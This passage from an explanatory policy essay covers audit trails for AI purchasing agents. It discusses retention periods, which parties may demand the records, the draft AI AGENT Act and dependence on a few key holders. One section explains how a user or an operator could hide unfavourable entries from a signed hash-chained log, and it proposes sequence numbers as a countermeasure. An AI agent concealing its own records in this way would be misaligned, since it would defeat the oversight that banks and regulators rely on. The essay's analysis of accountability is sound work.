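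American brokers are under closer supervision. FINRA, the industry body that oversees them, warns in its 2026 oversight report that an agent's multi-step reasoning can make results hard to trace or explain. It suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions, how to limit what agents can do, and where a person should step in. For generative AI in general, it mentions logging prompts and outputs and recording which version of a model the firm used. The report creates no new legal requirements, but brokers' existing record-keeping rules still apply. An agent that buys shares through a broker may therefore leave many more records than one that books a hotel.

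Keeping logs for six months is barely enough to cover a credit card dispute in the United States. If the hotel charges the card on 1 October and the user reports a billing error on the last possible day, 30 December, the issuer may take until 30 March to resolve it. An operator that keeps its logs for exactly six months could delete them on 1 April, so they might be gone by the time the user sued the operator.

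Companies could keep signed mandates, receipts and hashes for as long as anyone can sue, because these records are small. Captured web pages and full conversations take more space and reveal more about the user, so it makes sense to keep them for a shorter period and extend it if somebody disputes the purchase.

Luitel would divide the record-keeping among the companies. The agent's provider would keep the instruction and the limits that the user approved. The retailer would record which rule it tested, when, and with what result. The payment service would keep the reference that links its record to the others, and the user would get a receipt in plain language. This avoids storing everybody's purchases in one place, but a bank might need answers from three companies before it could decide a case. An independent archive would be quicker to search and harder for an operator to tamper with,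 but it would attract thieves and need funding.

GLEIF (2026), the foundation that manages the global system of company identifiers, expects agents to work in groups, often for short periods. It says the parties responsible for them will have to issue, monitor and revoke credentials frequently, sometimes "on the fly". A bank might ask in January about an agent that existed for one hour the previous October, so somebody has to keep the history of its credentials as well as the keys that are currently valid.

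### Who may demand it

The parties to a dispute need different parts of the trail, and each would learn things it doesn't need if it received everything.

| Who asks | What they need for the $385 dispute | What a full trail would also give them |
|---|---|---|
| User | Everything the operator recorded about the booking | Details that could help someone evade the guardrail |
| User's bank | The instruction, the mandate, the signed checkout and the check's result | The reason for the trip, other searches |
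| Hotel | The mandate it accepted and its own checkout | The user's budget, rival hotels' offers |
| Regulator | Records of many bookings, to look for a pattern | Private details about many people |
| Court | Whatever bears on the claim | Material that may become public |

The user has the best claim to the records, since the agent acted for the user. In the EU, the general data protection law lets people request the personal data that a company holds about them, and the company must normally respond within a month. The AI Act's logging rules instead give access to authorities that make a reasoned request.

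The draft AI AGENT Act would give the records to the user and doesn't mention banks or hotels. It would also forbid an agent to share user data except as reasonably necessary for the services the user has delegated. An operator could cite this rule to refuse a bank's request for the records, so the user might have to collect them and pass them on. This would protect privacy, but the user could leave out unfavorable parts, so the bank would need a way to detect omissions.

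A regulator needs access to detect patterns of violations that no single user could document. One bad booking may be an accident, but a thousand similar ones suggest that the refund check doesn't work. Under the draft, the FTC could deregister an operator over such a pattern. The regulator could start with totals, such as how many bookings the check examined and stopped, and ask for individual records only when the totals look wrong.

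### What a partial trail can hide

Suppose the user wrote, "Book a refundable room near the hospital for at most $400, because my operation may move. If nothing refundable is left, take any room." A bank doesn't need the medical information in the first sentence, but the second sentence may decide the case because it gives the permission that the operator relied on. A user who discloses only the words "refundable room … for at most $400" tells the truth but leaves out that permission.

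An operator can do the same with its log. If the refund check failed twice and then passed, the operator might disclose only the last result. The signature on that entry would be valid, and the operator could prove the entry's place in a hash chain by supplying only the hashes of the other entries.

Sequence numbers help with this. If the bank receives entries 1, 2 and 5, it knows that entries 3 and 4 are missing and can ask why. A standard could also list the fields that nobody may withhold in a dispute, such as the full set of conditions, every result of the relevant check and the time of each. The user could then black out "because my operation may move" but not the sentence about taking any room.

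Somebody has to confirm that the blacked-out words are irrelevant. A neutral examiner could read the whole trail and tell the bank only what bears on the dispute. But an hour of an expert's time may cost more than the $385 room booking, so this would suit a $40,000 transfer better. For small sums, a program could search the hidden text for conditions and exceptions. It would probably miss some, and the bank would have to trust whoever ran it.

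The draft's right to records doesn't cover records that the user had the agent delete. Someone who clears the conversation for privacy in October could find in January that the best evidence of the refund condition is gone. A dishonest user might delete a conversation that gave permission to book any room, then deny having given it. In either case, a court or a bank shouldn't assume that the missing instruction favored the operator, or that the operator had hidden it.

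EU data protection law lets a company refuse to erase personal data that it needs to establish, exercise or defend a legal claim. This exception doesn't justify keeping every conversation forever in case someone sues. An operator could remove the conversation from its ordinary systems at once, keep an encrypted copy until the time for disputes has passed, and tell the user when that copy will be deleted. The AI AGENT Act could adopt a similar rule, but the current draft doesn't make clear whether keeping data for a possible dispute counts as necessary for the service.

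### A few key holders

Much of the evidence depends on a few companies. AWS signs the attestations from Nitro Enclaves, card networks issue the tokens, and the operator of a transparency log decides which entries to accept. This concentration helps a bank, which can learn to verify evidence from three or four large companies but not from thousands of operators, each with its own keys and formats.

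The arrangement also gives those companies power over everyone else. An operator that loses its cloud account can no longer produce the attestations that merchants expect, and an agent that a card network rejects can't pay with that network's tokens. A company may also hold several roles that would be safer to separate. Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce* describes how American Express lets cardholders authorize agents, see which ones have access and review outstanding purchase intentions in its app. Such a record is useful because the agent's operator doesn't control it. But American Express also issues cards, writes its network's rules and handles disputes, so it could end up holding the main evidence in disputes where it might bear the loss.

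Standards could reduce this dependence. Merchants could accept attestations from several platforms, and services could send each receipt to more than one log. Users should be able to export their records with the signatures intact, so that they keep the evidence when they leave a service. A saved proof from a log can still be verified after the log shuts down if someone also kept the log's public key.

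The AI AGENT Act would limit platforms' power over agents. Under the June draft, a platform that turned an agent away on security grounds would have to report its reasons to the FTC and give the operator time (tentatively 14 days) to fix the problem. The operator could then appeal. But these rules cover consumer-facing services, so they may not apply to a cloud company's attestation service or the operator of a transparency log.

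Certification would cost small operators more per payment than large ones. If an annual audit cost $50,000, an invented figure, an operator with 10 million payments a year would pay half a cent for each, while one with 20,000 would pay $2.50. The protected hardware is a much smaller obstacle, at about $138 a month for the machine that Jin and colleagues used.

The draft would burden even people who run agents only for personal use, because it defines them as providers. Someone with an open-source agent on a home computer would have to register with the FTC before the agent could use a large platform's interface. The FTC might make registration easy by accepting a short declaration. When setting a fine, the FTC would also count each affected user as a separate violation, which would keep potential fines low for very small operators.

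Lawmakers could exempt small operators, but criminals and careless companies might then run many small agents instead of one large one. Requirements based on how much money an agent can move would be harder to exploit. An agent that can spend no more than $50 a day might need only a signed log and a cap that the card issuer enforces, while one that can move $40,000 would need a certified guardrail and an attestation. Small operators could also share a certified guardrail, which would save them most of the cost of testing, but a single flaw in it would affect all of them.
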